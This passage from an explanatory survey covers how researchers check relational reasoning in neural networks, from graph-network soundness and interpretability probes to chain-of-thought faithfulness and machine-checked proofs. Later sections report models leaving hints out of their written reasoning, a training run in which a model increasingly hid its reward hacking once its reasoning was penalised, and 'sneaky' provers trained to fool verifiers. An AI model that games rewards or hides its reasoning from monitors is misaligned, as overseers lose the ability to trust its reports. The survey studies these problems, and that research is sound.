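The second row also limits what a soundness test can do. If we reverse a network's answers, the rule "everything is accepted" is unsound for the reversed network exactly when the original accepts some node. A program that could always decide soundness could therefore also answer the question in that row, which is impossible. Morris and colleagues' classification of channels avoids this problem because it isn't guaranteed to give an answer in every case. Some channels could be neither provably increasing nor provably unbounded, but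 almost no channels in their experiments fell into this group.

Sälzer proved the hardness result in the last row in November 2026, from an idea that came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The proof turns a long computation into a graph:

1. A label can be a fraction with any number of digits, so a single label can record the entire memory of a simple computer.
2. The root of a tree stores the computer's first and last states. Its two children store the first and last states of each half of the computation, and so on down to the leaves, which store two successive states.
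3. The graph network checks that every leaf is a legal step and that the halves fit together, and passes any error up to the root.

A tree of depth 20 covers about a million steps, yet no node has more than three neighbours, and the network needs only a modest number of layers. The network accepts some graph exactly when the computer has a successful run, so deciding whether it accepts any graph is as hard as predicting an exponentially long computation. This result applies to graphs whose labels are measurements. The rows above cover knowledge graphs, where each label is either present or absent.

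These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than the networks in the proofs. There is little practical experience so far. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) leaves a broader implementation of its method to future work. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that summing over the whole graph, which is common in networks that classify entire graphs, makes verification much harder.

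Both papers study networks with limited precision because computers round numbers. Most of the proofs in this section do not account for this rounding. Suppose each infected contact adds 0.1 and the threshold is 1. In exact arithmetic, ten contacts reach the threshold. A computer that adds 0.1 ten times in standard double precision gets 0.9999999999999999, so the network predicts nothing. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the last digit, so a rule that barely passes on its smallest dataset might fail on a larger one. A user can guard against this by accepting a rule only if it passes with some margin. The first flu rule clears the threshold by 0.1, far more than any rounding error in such a small network, while the rule with two infected contacts only just reaches it.

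## Tracing relations through the hidden states of transformers

The soundness tests for graph networks work only if adding facts cannot lower an output. The transformers behind today's language models lack this property, since adding a single "not" can reverse an answer. Researchers therefore rely mostly on experiments to find out how a language model handles relations.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a hidden vector for each one. Each layer updates these vectors using attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position.

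Take the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin". Getting there seems to take two facts, joined like the conditions of a rule:

```
answer(x, y) ← inState(x, z) ∧ capital(z, y)
```

Here x is Dallas, z is Texas and y is Austin. But the model never writes "Texas". It may have worked out the state internally, or it may have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". To find out which, researchers can go through these steps:

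1. Propose a middle step, in this case Texas.
2. Find hidden vectors from which a simple formula, called a *probe*, can recover it.
3. Change the step inside the network, for example to California, without touching the words of the question. This is an *intervention*.
4. See whether the answer changes as predicted, here to Sacramento.
5. Repeat the measurements on a control model that lacks the supposed mechanism.

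Stopping after step 2 is risky, because a vector can contain information that later layers never use.

### Reading a relation with one matrix

The simplest probes deal with a single relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". By the middle layers, the hidden vector for the name already carries many facts about him. The researchers tested whether one matrix per relation is enough to pick out the right fact:

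```
o ≈ β W s + b
```

Here s is the hidden vector at the last token of the name, and o is the late-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. W is an estimate of how o changes when s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The factor β corrects this estimate, which understates the size of the changes.

They then compared the formula's answers with the model's on other subjects. They call the share of matches "faithfulness", but it is a fidelity score, and it compares only the first token of each answer. For the model GPT-J, the score exceeded 60% on almost half of 47 relations. It was low for some others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, even though the test included only facts that the model got right.

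Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to find what change to the subject would produce a different answer. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the formula is 2s + 1, Miles Davis is 3 and trumpet is 7. If guitar is 11, the subject has to increase by (11 − 7) / 2 = 2. They made the corresponding change to the hidden vector for Miles Davis and checked whether the model now output "guitar". Such edits did let them control the model's output.

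In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why the formula's scores vary so much between relations. On OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the formula agreed with the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They could predict the scores fairly well without using the relation, so this gap doesn't necessarily show that "father of" is a more complicated relation than "capital of". To make the predictions, they estimated which words the model was ready to produce about each subject after the neutral words "is known for", and checked how highly the model's eventual answer ranked among them. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the formula's score.

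A high score may therefore mean mainly that the answer is prominent in the subject's vector. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, compared with 11% for the father when it wrote freely about a person.

Some of the scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. For the question of where people studied, the model's next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula that always produced "University" would match the model 59% of the time without distinguishing between people. The score for capitals covers only 24 countries, and Rohweder and colleagues chose the best layer and scaling factor using the same subjects they scored.

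*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe directly on the model's answer probabilities instead of estimating W from small changes. It also proposes a measure that flags cases where a model gives nearly the same answer to every input, because any probe can match the model in those cases. When the question was whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, the probe's divergence from the model was about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B, where 0 is a perfect match. Rewording the question also changed the results. An accurate description of a network should reproduce its mistakes, and the probe could approximately recover Llama's wrong answers about which statements are subjective, a task Llama did poorly.

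### Swapping Texas for California

To study the Dallas question, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how parts of a network influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one:

1. Train a stand-in for the model's MLPs. It consists of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. People label a feature by reading texts that activate it.
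2. Run the model on the prompt, record its attention patterns, and keep them fixed.
3. Wherever the stand-in's output differs from the real MLP's, add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
4. Draw an arrow from one feature to another if the first affects the second. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times the weight between them.
5. Delete the nodes and arrows that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.

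In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". The graph also has arrows directly from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut seems to exist alongside the two-step route.

These findings describe the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

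For the swap, they first ran the same question about Oakland to find the model's California features. They then went back to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

That answer is far better evidence than another wrong answer would have been, because random damage to a network can also stop it from saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, although they chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features. The swap shows that the model can reach a capital through a state, but it does not measure how much of the original "Austin" came from that route rather than the shortcut.

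### What the Dallas graph leaves out

The error nodes guarantee that the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt being explained, so this agreement is not evidence for the explanation. Without error nodes, the best stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model on only half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the stand-in's reconstruction of the MLP outputs had an average error of 21.7%.

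There is no overall figure for how much of the computation the Dallas diagram covers. Deleting weak nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. The published diagram is a further simplification, drawn by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score such diagrams, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. An example graph for a different prompt scored 0.61 on a strict measure of completeness before any nodes were deleted. A score of 1 would mean that no influence came from error nodes.

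The number of steps also depends on the stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues tried the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with two kinds. One produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, and the other merged them into features in the first layer. The merged version is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. A reader who counts the steps in a graph may be counting a property of the stand-in. (The coordinate argument about PrediNet gives a related reason for caution, since several sets of features can describe one computation.)

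For relational questions, the most serious omission comes from fixing the attention patterns. The graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. If a prompt mentioned both Dallas and Oakland and asked about one of them, the graph could show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not how the model picked the right city. Linking the right things is a large part of relational reasoning.

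The Dallas case may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes.

### Attention heads that keep track of roles

Other research studies attention directly. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which came up earlier because of its resemblance to the Abstractor, gives models short patterns of arbitrary words to continue:

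```
lo fe lo     ba ti ba     ku mo ...
```

Each group has the form ABA, so the next word is "ku". The words are arbitrary, so the model cannot have memorised the sequence. The paper attributes the answer to three kinds of attention heads, which are the separate units that move information within a layer:

- Heads in the early layers compare the words in a group and mark each with its role, so "ku" becomes an A and "mo" a B.
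- Heads in the middle layers use the earlier groups to predict the next role, which is A.
- Heads in the later layers look up which word has role A in the current group and return "ku".

To identify these heads, the researchers copied the outputs of individual heads between prompts with different patterns or with words in different roles, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

These roles act as variables in a rule. In the form ABA, the same variable occurs twice, like the disease y in the better rule for alice's diagnosis. But the main experiments use artificial patterns, so they do not show that the same heads connect Dallas with Texas.

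### The middle step in many questions

One successful swap could be luck, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 50 two-step questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens, which is quicker than attribution graphs. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's hidden vectors that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. Researchers can list the words that a hidden vector most strongly promotes, or swap one word's direction for another's.

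For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6.

The predicted answer became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. The remaining trials are hard to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, or its representation of the middle step may not match the direction of any single word.

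The successful swaps might also have changed the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer. Swapping the middle step had its effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

In another experiment, a readable middle step affected one task but not another. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, so someone who only read the hidden vectors would have concluded that it played the same role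 in both. The pattern held across eight passages.

Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) mentions a less favourable result by other researchers, in which the lens suggested a strategy that interventions did not confirm.

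### Models that reason without words

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Latent reasoning models* instead feed the final hidden vector at one position back in as the next input, typically six times, before they answer in words. This takes less compute, but it leaves no text for a person to inspect.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (April 2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined two methods for training latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI, applied to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. On two sets of logic puzzles about chains of categories ("every A is a B, every B is a C"), the models mostly did not need their hidden steps, and nearly always gave the same answers when the researchers removed them. Coconut scored just as well without these steps, although earlier researchers had suggested that it uses them to search several branches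 of a puzzle at once.

Arithmetic was different, and the widely quoted figure of 65–93% applies only to arithmetic. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten vocabulary items closest to each hidden step. The number 30 ranked first at an early step, 40 at a later one, and 70 at the last. A program then worked backwards from the answer to check whether every number in the solution appeared before the result that depends on it.

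The program found a complete solution for 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. These figures count a number as present if it appears in the question, which seems reasonable because a model can look back at the question instead of copying the number. Without this allowance, the share was 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and only 8–17% for the other three models. The allowance does not make the test trivial, because the program found solutions to other problems only 2–8% of the time.

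They also tested the steps by changing the question. If Carmen solves 2 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the hidden step that showed 30 should show 20. For Coconut on GPT-2, they confirmed every step of a solution in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. But they describe their evidence as correlational, since they never altered the hidden steps themselves.

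In June 2026, Aswal and colleagues added controls and interventions. One control model followed Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned tokens as its hidden steps, so it never fed a hidden vector back in. Another kept the feedback but trained on the stages in a partly random order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models based on GPT-2, before and after the hidden steps were removed.

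| | Logic, with steps | Logic, removed | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control without feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Control with altered training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On the logic puzzles, the control without feedback showed the same apparent search pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, correct intermediate values could be read from the control's hidden steps more often than from CODI's, even though the control depended less on those steps. Removing them lowered the control's score by 5 points and CODI's by 16.

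According to the paper's introduction, such patterns appear "even in untrained models". The paper's results do not support this, because GPT-2 without further training scored near zero in both tests.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two groups agree that the hidden steps do little on logic puzzles but matter for arithmetic. In their arithmetic tests, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for a whole solution in a workable order, while Aswal and colleagues looked for single values and checked whether each hidden step matched the corresponding line of the solution. Carmen's problem would pass the first test and mostly fail the second, because 40 does not appear until several steps after 30. Aswal and colleagues did not search their controls for whole solutions, so it is unknown whether the controls contain any.

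The disagreement is about what a readable solution proves. Dilgren and Wiegreffe take one as a sign that the models "often implement the expected solution". The controls undermine the narrower claim that feeding hidden vectors back in produces the readable values. They do not settle whether the models compute with those values, because the control without feedback had also learned from worked solutions and could have been computing those values too.

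Removing the hidden steps does not fully settle that either. The control with the altered training order did better on arithmetic without them. Yet when Aswal and colleagues inserted its hidden steps from one problem while it worked on another, its output moved strongly towards the answer to the first problem. The model used the steps when they were present but could also work without them, much as a Relation Network can give the same answer after losing either of two redundant pairs.

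In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude more optimistically that hidden steps faithfully encode reasoning that researchers can steer. However, their results depend on the kind of intervention. Removing all the hidden steps changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting all the hidden steps from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for transplanted written reasoning. Adjusting an early step in the direction that favours the correct answer changed 24.1%, but because this edit was designed to change the answer, it cannot show that the step contained readable reasoning.

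The decoded arithmetic solutions are plausible accounts of what small latent reasoning models do, and they are better supported for Coconut on GPT-2 than for the other models. A stronger test would be to swap an intermediate value inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas. Changing Carmen's 30 to 20, for example, should lower the answer from 70 to 60.

### What a user can check

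Suppose a user receives the Dallas diagram as an explanation. Its claims differ in how easy they are to check:

| Claim | What a user can do |
|---|---|
| Austin is the right answer | Look up which state Dallas is in and what its capital is |
| These features stand for Texas | Read the texts that activate them in the published interactive graph |
| Changing Texas to California gives Sacramento | Trust the researchers, or have someone repeat the test on an open model |
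| The model chose the right words to connect | Nothing, since the graph does not cover attention |

Looking up the two facts can verify the answer, but not whether the model used the shortcut. Reading the texts a label is based on can reveal details that the label omits. For instance, one feature in the Texas group responds to texts about law and government in Texas.

A user can also test the explanation by asking the model questions. If it gives the correct capital but does not correctly identify the state Dallas is in, the two-step explanation becomes doubtful. Replacing Dallas with small towns makes a memorised shortcut less likely, because few texts mention an obscure town together with its state capital. Correct answers about many such towns would suggest that the model combines facts, but would not show where or how it does so.

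A non-specialist reading a published account can ask whether the researchers predicted a specific new answer, how many questions they tried, and whether a control model showed the same pattern. To meet the first criterion, the model must output a predicted answer such as "Sacramento", not just stop outputting "Austin".

Checking the features themselves takes much longer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a manual analysis of the Dallas graph took several days of annotating printed activations before it produced an alternative hypothesis. For open models, the website Neuronpedia provides Jacobian lens readouts, so a user can look for "spider" without writing code. But finding the word would not establish that the model used it, as the Spanish passages show.

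## Written reasoning and machine-checked proofs from language models

Finding a concept such as "Texas" inside a network takes access to its weights and a good deal of skill. A language model can also write an explanation, either in ordinary words or as a formal proof that a program checks. A reader can often use such an explanation to confirm the answer, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network arrived at it.

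### A family puzzle, line by line

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave language models 500 family puzzles. In one of them, Julia is female, Ben and Eric are male, Ben is a parent of Eric, and Julia and Ben are siblings. What is Julia to Eric? A model that writes out its reasoning might produce this:

1. Ben is a parent of Eric.
2. Julia is Ben's sibling and she is female, so she is Ben's sister.
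3. A parent's sister is an aunt, so Julia is Eric's aunt.

A reader can check line 1 and both facts behind line 2 against the puzzle, and line 3 against the definition of "aunt." If all three lines pass, the answer is right, so the text works as a certificate.

A reader who checks each line also catches steps that are true but irrelevant. In another puzzle, Adam is married to Kevin, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is what Adam is to Iris. "Adam is married to Kevin, so he is a husband" is correct, but it gives his relation to Kevin instead of the answer, "son-in-law".

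In the main test, Pashby asked his models for only the answer, so they did not write any steps. He also gave them a second version of each puzzle that used made-up words and defined them, such as "nuk(x, y) means x is a parent of y". The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the models could write up to about 512 tokens of reasoning before answering.

| | Ordinary words | Made-up words | Made-up words, with reasoning |
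|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 95.4 |

Three of the four models hardly needed written steps for the ordinary version. If one of them prints the three lines about Julia, it may have been able to answer "aunt" before writing any of them.

The drop in the second column is also a problem for the explanation. "A parent's sister is an aunt" still applies when the puzzle calls parents "nuk", so a model that simply applied this rule would do equally well on both versions. Pashby notes that the models may still apply one rule to both but make mistakes earlier, when they read the definitions. About half of Qwen3.8-27B's answers to the made-up version were not on the list of accepted words, so some of its failures concern the form of the answer. Either way, the written rule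 leaves out something that affects the answer.

### Whether the steps produced the answer

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for written reasoning to be a faithful explanation. Changing a step should be able to change the answer. The answer should come from the steps rather than from something else, such as a hint in the question. The steps should mention everything that affected the answer. The reasoning should also be correct, which they call soundness, a meaning unrelated to the sound rules discussed so far. This last condition fits badly with the others, because a true account of a model that reasons badly would contain bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still include the condition.

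In a common test, researchers add a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and look for cases where the model adopts the hinted answer. In 2025 results cited by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the models wrote justifications that omitted it. Barez and colleagues note that other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem. Both models are also now old.

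Readers can catch some failures in a model's written reasoning. For example, a model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 but then use 13, the correct length, when adding up the sides. Anyone following the steps will notice that the 13 came from somewhere else. Other failures can't be found by reading the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying digits, but an attribution graph showed that it had partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. Reading the description would not reveal this, because carrying digits is a valid way to add.

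Researchers often take a model's written reasoning at face value. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about written reasoning, and about 22% of them relied on the reasoning as an account of what the model was doing, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Measuring single steps

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changes where the reasoning is heading. They cut a model's text off before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included:

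```
importance = P(same answer | text including the step)
           − P(same answer | text before the step)
```

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about possible mistakes that look equally important on the page. The first was about checking the problem setup, and the probability did not change after it. The second was about checking the coordinates of one point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

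Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of the steps met this threshold when a small Qwen model worked on mathematics problems. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text. Even after special training, when they flagged the most suspicious 0.5% of steps in correct solutions, only 8–16% of the flagged steps were consequential. In wrong solutions, the figure was 55–60%, perhaps because the decisive step there is often just the sentence that states a wrong answer.

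The answer may still depend on the other 98% of steps. If a model always eventually states that Ben is Eric's parent, whatever it has written so far, adding that line changes no probabilities. The line then has an importance of zero, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic. Their measure finds the steps at which the outcome was still uncertain, and an easy puzzle may have no such steps.

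Deleting steps tests something closer to dependence. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They also gave models a single sentence alone. These are their percentages for school mathematics:

| | Answer changes when one step is missing | Same answer from one step alone |
|---|---|---|
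| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5 | 6.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 genuine and that of most general-purpose models decorative, which is somewhat more than their results support. Kimi-K2.5, whose reasoning they put in a separate category, "scaffolding", answered 2% of these problems correctly without written reasoning and 96% with it. The steps therefore mattered as a whole, even though the model could do without any one of them. Some steps may repeat others, and a capable model may work out a missing step again.

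The opposite result is ambiguous too. When given one step, o4-mini almost never repeated its answer, which is strange because it can solve school problems unaided. The unusual prompt may have caused this. None of these tasks was about relations, and nobody seems to have run the deletion test on puzzles like Julia's, where we can tell from the puzzle itself which facts the answer needs.

### When training acts on the written reasoning

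One might try to improve the reasoning by penalising bad behaviour that appears in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a small training run, not part of any production model, accidentally did this with reward hacking. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns the training reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that does nothing except pass the tests.

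According to figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number the model never mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

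Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Penalizing the text rewards the model for changing what it writes, which is easier than changing how it behaves.

Ordinary progress may also weaken the connection. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models get better at reasoning without written steps as their basic training improves. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become a less reliable way to monitor more capable models.

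### Relating many things at once

The lines about Julia are easy to check partly because each combines only two or three facts. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tests how Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 perform as that number grows. The benchmark varies *relational complexity*, the smallest number of independent things that a solver must consider together to carry out one step.

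In one task, a model chooses the missing number in a grid from eight options. When each number equals the one before it plus a constant, the complexity is 2, and the models were at least 91% accurate even on 30-by-30 grids. When the last number in each row is the sum of the others, up to a change of sign, the complexity grows with the length of the row. Under this rule, only GPT-5.2 did better than guessing on 9-by-9 grids, with 21% accuracy, and no model did on larger grids.

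Problem size alone does not explain this. When the models had to decide whether all the molecules in a set shared the same chemical formula, accuracy rose from 56% for five molecules to 71% for fifty. A solver can compare one molecule at a time with the shared formula, so the complexity stays at 2 as the set grows.

By that reasoning, though, a row sum might also count as 2, since a solver can add one number at a time to a running total. The solver first has to discover that the rule is a sum, which may be the harder part. The benchmark's most dramatic result comes from a biology task in which the models had to name every organism in which a certain stretch of sequence had evolved independently. Their average accuracy fell from 35% with four such organisms to 1% with 25, but an answer counted only if the whole list was right. A model that got each organism right 77% of the time, independently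 of the others, would get all four right 35% of the time and all 25 right only 0.1% of the time. The observed fall is no steeper than that, so it doesn't show that relating the organisms to one another became harder.

Raising the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens barely helped, adding two or three points on two of the grid tasks and changing the chemistry results by 0.4% on average. A reader should therefore be most suspicious of a written step that combines many facts, and can reasonably ask for it to be split into smaller steps.

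### Handing the puzzle to a solver

A solver, meaning an ordinary program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, can combine a hundred facts as reliably as two. It needs them in a formal language, and language models are good at translation. This suggests a division of labour:

1. The language model translates the facts, the necessary background knowledge and the question into logic.
2. The solver searches for a derivation of the answer.
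3. The system returns the answer with the derivation, and a proof checker confirms that every line follows from earlier ones.

For Julia, the result could look like this:

```
1  female(julia)                                       given
2  sibling(julia, ben)                                 given
3  parent(ben, eric)                                   given
4  aunt(x, y) ← female(x) ∧ sibling(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y)   definition
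5  aunt(julia, eric)                                   from 1–4
```

The checker can confirm that lines 1 to 3 meet the conditions in line 4 without any idea of what an aunt is.

Two systems from 2023 established the approach. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, sent different kinds of problem to different solvers and returned any error messages to the language model so it could repair its translation. Across five sets of logic problems, it scored 18.4% higher on average than the same models with written reasoning. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, translated each problem several times and took a majority vote over the solver's answers. On one set of puzzles, a model with 15.5 billion parameters using LINC scored ten points higher than GPT-4 with written reasoning.

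The LINC researchers also found that translations often left out knowledge that was too obvious to state in the text. Line 4 supplies this kind of knowledge, since the puzzle never defines "aunt". Without that line, a solver for first-order logic reports that the answer is unknown. A Prolog program would report that Julia is not Eric's aunt, because it treats whatever it cannot prove as false.

Companies now use the same division of labour. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, turn a firm's policy document into logical rules that its staff can inspect, then compare a chatbot's answers with those rules.

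Language models increasingly write whole mathematical proofs in the language of a proof checker such as Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved five of the six problems from 2025, and systems in 2026 have gone well beyond competition problems. These proofs can be far too long to read, but the checker can confirm that they are valid without anyone reading them.

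### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Suppose the language model makes one slip and writes the parent fact about Ben and Eric the wrong way round. It also supplies two true pieces of background knowledge, that siblings have the same parents and that a female child is a daughter:

```
1  female(julia)                              given
2  sibling(julia, ben)                        given
3  parent(eric, ben)                          given (reversed)
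4  parent(z, x) ← sibling(x, y) ∧ parent(z, y)   siblings share parents
5  daughter(x, z) ← female(x) ∧ parent(z, x)     definition
6  parent(eric, julia)                        from 2, 3, 4
7  daughter(julia, eric)                      from 1, 5, 6
```

Every step is valid, so the checker accepts the proof that Julia is the daughter of her own nephew. Rechecking it, even with a different checker, would give the same result. The error is in how the English sentence was translated into line 3, and proof checkers do not check that translation.

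A person still has to check that the premises and the conclusion mean what they should, which is often little work. In this proof, the reader has to compare lines 1 to 3 with the puzzle, judge whether lines 4 and 5 are true, and confirm that line 7 answers the question. The reader can ignore the derivation in between, however long it is. A fixed template can help by printing line 3 as "Eric is a parent of Ben", which anyone can compare with the original. Using a language model to translate the lines back into English is riskier, because it may output the intended sentence even when the formal line is wrong, which would hide the error.

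Besides reversed arguments, a reader should check for premises that assume the answer. The model might add the answer, aunt(julia, eric), as a premise, and a one-line proof would then be valid. Any premise that doesn't come from a sentence in the puzzle should be true in general, like the definition of an aunt.

Contradictory premises are harder to spot. If a translation lists Ben as both male and female and also states that nobody is both, a solver for full first-order logic can prove any statement, however unrelated. One precaution is to have the solver try to prove the opposite conclusion as well. If it proves both, the premises contradict each other. A theorem can also be provable only because it describes things that don't exist. For example, "Everyone who is their own parent is a doctor" is provable in any family where nobody is their own parent.

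This method also suits only conclusions that follow from true premises. A proof that alice has flu would need a false premise, such as "everyone with a fever who has met a flu patient has flu".

### What the checker certifies

A checked proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not show how the network reached that conclusion. The network could guess the answer "aunt" and construct the proof afterwards, or try a thousand proofs and keep the only one the checker accepts.

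In the solver design, the proof shows how the answer was produced from the translated premises, because the solver derives the answer. If someone deletes sibling(julia, ben) from the premises, the solver can no longer derive "aunt", and a person can predict this from the proof. But the translation itself happens in hidden vectors, and the proof contains no trace of it. A model that solved the puzzle first could choose premises that lead to its answer. Networks with named concepts have much the same problem, since a person can check the logic but has to find out separately whether "pedestrian" means a pedestrian.

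A proof for one puzzle also does not predict the model's next answer. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered "son-in-law" to a puzzle about Adam and Iris in ordinary words but wrongly answered "husband" to the version in made-up words. A valid proof for the first version would not have predicted that error.

This matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the network's unproved answers, though little to someone who only wants to know whether Julia is Eric's aunt.

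### Training models to write what others can check

Most answers will never come with a formal proof, so researchers have also tried to make ordinary written solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, against a weaker one, the verifier, on school mathematics. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the researchers repeated the process for several rounds.

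The sneaky role matters because a prover that only had to convince the verifier could learn to exploit its weaknesses. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier to judge, both for the verifier and for people with limited time. The prover was somewhat less accurate than one trained only for correct answers.

This training is meant to help the reader. The verifier judges whether a solution is correct, so the reward does not depend on whether the solution describes how the prover actually found the answer. A helpful prover that guessed the answer and then wrote a clear, correct derivation would earn the full reward.

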